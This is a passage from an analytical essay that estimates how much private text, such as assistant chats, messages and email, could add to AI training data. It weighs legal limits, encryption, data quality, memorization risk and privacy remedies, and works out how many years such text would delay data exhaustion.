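If people typed one word for every ten they got back, they would have typed 10 billion words a day, or about 5T tokens a year. If all assistants together now handle ten times as much text as OpenAI's did then, people type about 50T tokens a year. That is as much as a billion people typing 100 words a day, or about two short emails each.

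Use of assistants has grown so fast that the retention period hardly matters. If use grew tenfold in two and a half years, everything people have ever typed to assistants equals a little over one year of typing at the present rate. If companies kept all of it, the stock would then be between 50T and 60T, or about a tenth of the indexed web.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Some of the 100 billion words went to programs that call the models without anyone typing, which would make the estimate too high. People also paste documents and code into their messages, so a count of everything they submit would be much larger than a count of what they wrote themselves.

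## Judging how much of this text could be used for training

Even in the high case above, messages and email contain only about 25 times as much text as the indexed web. Writers who argue that AI has plenty of data left often give far larger multiples, but they don't always compare text with text.

### What the multiples compare

Educating Silicon estimates that all the useful text in the world comes to perhaps 2,000T, about nine tenths of it stored messages and email. This total is about 130 times the 15T on which Meta trained Llama 3, 12 to 33 times the post's estimate of high-quality web text, and 4 times Epoch's figure for the raw indexed web. The comparison with Epoch's figure is the fairest, because the private text is also raw.

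*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay by Trask and Strahm for the think tank Institute for Progress, gives a much larger multiple. They estimate that the world's digitized data totals 180 to 200 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), which they describe as over a million times what leading models trained on. The largest training set they list takes up 180 terabytes, so their own numbers give a ratio of about a billion.

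Very little of the 180 zettabytes can be text. Trask and Strahm count 6 terabytes per trillion tokens, so 2,000T tokens would take up 12,000 terabytes, or one part in 15 million of the total. Even the high estimate for messages and email is only one part in 2.3 million. If all 180 zettabytes were text, there would be almost 4T tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, about a quarter of Llama 3's training set.

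The figure may be a yearly flow rather than a stock. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that people and machines create, capture or copy 33 zettabytes of data in a year. Growth of 27 percent a year would bring that flow to 180 zettabytes in 2025.

Trask and Strahm mean data such as health records, financial transactions, factory sensor readings and unpublished research, and they don't say that it is text. Organizations keep checking such data because they depend on it, so a small fraction could be very valuable for specialized systems. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the data would improve a general language model. Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that training on one type of data seems to help somewhat with others, but that he was "not very hopeful about that approach".

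OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 percent of all data. This is hardly independent support, since Trask founded OpenMined and the article uses the same 180-zettabyte figure.

Mark Zuckerberg's comparison of Meta's data with Common Crawl does not concern text either. On an earnings call in February 2024, he spoke of "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images and tens of billions of public videos" (quoted in Sternlicht (2024), *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI*). In the longer quotation on Investment Wiki, he mentions text posts only after making the comparison. Educating Silicon used a secondhand version of the remark to support its 140T estimate of Facebook's text, but the remark does not support that estimate.

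### The law on public posts and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues give three reasons why text outside the public web is less useful for training than its size suggests. Training on it would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, its quality is probably lower, and rival companies each hold part of it. The legal obstacle has proved weaker for public posts than for private messages, at least in the EU.

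According to Mondaq, Meta has trained its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe since 27 May 2025, about a year later than planned. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, reports that Meta worked with the Irish data protection regulator in the meantime, gave users a right to object and added technical measures to de-identify the data.

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction to stop Meta from using its users' data for training. Heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court held that Meta had a legitimate interest and did not need users' consent. The court accepted that training needs large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymize all of it, and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

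EU law gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as details of a person's health. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that the court saw no bar to using such data when people post it publicly about themselves, because they must know that anybody can see it. For sensitive facts about somebody else, the court thought the ban on using them applies only once that person asks for their removal, but it was not entirely sure.

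The decision is final only in the urgent proceedings, and the parties can still bring a full case. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), regulators also disagreed, with the Irish authority in favor and the Hamburg commissioner still critical.

The ruling also covers fairly little text. Roughly a tenth of Facebook's users live in the EU. If they write a tenth of its text, and all of that text were public, it would amount to 5T to 20T, or 1 to 4 percent of the indexed web.

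The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids intercepting or storing private communications without the consent of the users concerned, with narrow exceptions. It has covered messaging apps since December 2020. A company that wanted to train on chats would probably need consent from everyone in them. The Cologne court's argument about sensitive data would not help the company, because people don't expect strangers to read their messages.

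The United States has no general federal privacy law, and users there have no comparable federal right to object to training on their public posts. A platform's terms usually give it a broad license to use what users post. Anyone else needs their own license or must rely on fair use, a copyright exception whose application to AI training is still disputed.

The main US statute on private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars a provider from disclosing a message's contents to others unless the sender or a recipient consents, but it restricts the provider's own use much less. A lot therefore depends on what the company has promised its users. The Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that quietly changing those promises to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. Some states add stricter rules, such as California's requirement that everyone in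 a confidential conversation consent to its interception.

### Who holds the text and who can read it

Even where the law allows training, a developer needs a readable copy of the text. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a chat hold the keys, and Meta cannot read the messages it carries. Apple's iMessage works the same way, as have personal chats on Messenger by default since December 2023. Backups are a partial exception. Educating Silicon notes that WhatsApp backs up chats by default and did so without encryption until recently, but Google or Apple generally holds these copies.

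Tencent, which runs WeChat, can read its users' messages. WeChat carries 45 billion of the 200 billion daily messages in Educating Silicon's count. If its messages are of average length and are kept as long as those on other services, it would hold about 150T of the 650T in storage. Most of the rest is on Meta's apps, and Meta can't read most of it.

Email is more accessible, because the large providers can read their users' mailboxes. If Educating Silicon's figure of 400T for Gmail is right, Gmail is the largest readable collection in any of these estimates, at nearly four fifths the size of the indexed web. But Educating Silicon doubts that Google could ever train on it, for privacy reasons.

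These collections belong to competitors, which supports Epoch's point about fragmentation. Some owners sell access. Reddit, for example, has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024. X lets its owner train Grok models on posts but has forbidden outside developers to train models on them since June 2025. Policies on recorded speech vary too. Nature reports that Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trains on transcripts after removing identifying details.

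There is also a small trade in company archives. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* describes startups that sell their internal messages when they close, usually for $10,000 to $100,000. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of messages and email, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes report. The broker SimpleClosure says it removes personal details before a sale. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that the broker handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, so the average deal was probably near the bottom of that price range.

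The amount of text is tiny. If 100 companies each had 50 employees who wrote 2,000 words every working day for 13 years, together they would have about 0.04T, less than a ten-thousandth of the indexed web. Many buyers build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practice office tasks, so they don't seem to be buying the text for its volume.

Companies can also use private text without training on it. OpenMined points to tools that let a model look up a firm's documents and messages when somebody asks a question.

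### Lower quality

Villalobos and colleagues say that social media text is "probably substantially lower" in quality than web text, but they don't measure what it adds to a model. The indirect evidence is mixed. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, which is a lot for a collection of about 0.6T, though the price also covers new posts. Educating Silicon says a reasonable fraction of Twitter could be useful. But a six-word chat message makes little sense without the conversation around it, and many emails are automated notices.

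Duplicates may have some value for training, though the estimates of email assume they have none. The FineWeb paper, which describes a collection of 15T tokens of filtered English web text, found that full deduplication, which would have left only 3T to 4T tokens, made models worse. Keeping some copies gives popular pages more weight, but that is a weaker reason to keep copies of a delivery notice sent to a million people.

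If 20 percent of web text is good enough for training, which is within Epoch's range, but only 5 percent of private text is, each private token is worth a quarter of a web token. Educating Silicon's 1,850T tokens of messages and email would then be worth about 460T tokens of web text, which is less than the indexed web contains. These pass rates are only illustrative, but they show how much adjusting for quality can shrink a large stock.

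### Memorization

Privacy would be a problem even for a company with lawful access to private text. Language models store some passages word for word, and a person who types the beginning of one may get the rest back.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested this on email using Pythia, a family of open models whose training data includes the Enron emails. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 emails and compared its continuation with the email's next 50 tokens.

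The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, reproduced 3.84 percent of the continuations exactly when it always output the most likely next token. The smallest, with 1 billion, reproduced 0.74 percent. For 7.80 percent of the emails, the largest model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing the original with at most five tokens changed. It reproduced none of 2,000 emails from outside its training data.

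That last result matters because a model can sometimes guess a stock phrase or copy text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that a high success rate measured only on training text could be mistaken for memorization. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) extracted about 5 to 6 percent of Enron samples from the same Pythia model, using different rules for what counts as a match.

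The rate for a typical mailbox may well be lower. The Enron collection contains many duplicates, Pythia's training data included several copies of it, and repetition makes memorization more likely. An outsider would also seldom know the first 50 tokens of a private email. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of training sequences. But Educating Silicon estimates 11 billion unique emails a day, or 20 trillion over five years. If even the lowest rate held at that scale, a model would memorize passages from 20 billion emails.

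### Remedies and their costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance called δ. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

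In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) measured how differential privacy affects the usefulness of synthetic text. They fine-tuned five models on three collections of text, had the models write synthetic texts, and trained a classifier on those texts. At ε = 1, accuracy in identifying a book's genre fell from between 31 and 40 percent to about 10 percent. Accuracy in identifying a cause of death fell only from 87 or 88 percent to between 84 and 87 percent. The genre task had 227 categories, so it probably depended more on details that the noise destroyed.

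The synthetic texts also became shorter, by between about 43 percent and 83 percent. The paper gives the lower figure as 77 percent, but the lengths shrank by a factor of 1.77, which is a reduction of about 43 percent.

These results may overstate how much damage noise would do in a large training run, because the experiments used only about 6,000 to 14,000 texts per collection and noise does less damage when there are more records. But the privacy guarantee covers one record at a time, so a secret that people repeat in forty replies has much weaker protection than one that appears in a single email.

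Another proposal is to train models where the data is stored. In federated learning, each phone or company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Trusted hardware can do something similar in a data center by hiding the data from the operator and certifying which program ran. Either approach would make fragmentation less of a problem, since rivals would not have to hand over their archives. Neither prevents memorization, so both would need differential privacy or some other protection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) found that decentralized AI still lacks rigorous cost comparisons with centralized systems.

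Trask and Strahm go further with what they call attribution-based control, in which data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data supports, and users would decide which sources contribute to an answer. Owners could then charge for each use instead of selling a copy once. The model would have to keep sources separate, for example in parts that each owner trains or in databases that the model consults. As evidence they cite RETRO and ATLAS, which consult a database and matched GPT-3 with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters.

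They compare the extra computation to that required by HTTPS, the encryption that websites use, but give no measurement for a complete system. The comparison is hard to accept for homomorphic encryption, one of the tools they list. This lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but usually slows the work by orders of magnitude. The comparison is more plausible for trusted hardware.

### How much time the text would buy

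Added text delays the exhaustion date by less than its size suggests, because training sets grow exponentially. Epoch's growth factor of 2.4 a year equals 0.38 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The delay is:

**Extra years = log10(1 + A ÷ P) ÷ 0.38**

In the table, A is the added text and P is the public text, set at 510T. The table assumes that added text is as good as web text. Its last column uses the slower growth of the largest disclosed datasets since 2024, a factor of about 1.7 (0.23 orders of magnitude) a year.

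| Text added | Amount | Extra years at 0.38 | Extra years at 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Facebook posts in the EU, high estimate | 20T | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Four social platforms, high estimate | 270T | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gmail | 400T | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Stored messages and email, Educating Silicon | 1,850T | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Ten times the indexed web | 5,100T | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Messages and email, high case | 12,900T | 3.7 | 6.2 |
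| A hundred times the indexed web | 51,000T | 5.3 | 8.7 |

A stock of text a million times the size of the indexed web would last about 16 years at Epoch's rate. The 95 percent interval for that rate runs from 0.27 to 0.48, so the delay from having ten times more text could be between 2.2 and 3.9 years.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a total of 3,000T would give a delay of about a year and a half. The formula gives 1.3 years if the public part is 1,000T, roughly the high estimate they include in that total, and 2.0 years if it is 510T. Villalobos later told Nature that a tenfold increase would add "around three years", which also fits the formula.

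The discounts shorten these delays considerably. If private text is worth a quarter as much as web text, all the messages and email in Educating Silicon's estimate would provide a delay of about nine months. Google alone, using Gmail, would gain about eleven weeks.

Developers are losing access to some of the public web. Nature reports that among the most-used high-quality web sources, the share of text off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3 percent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024. If developers lost a quarter of the whole indexed web, the exhaustion date would move about four months closer, which would cancel most of what the social platforms could add.
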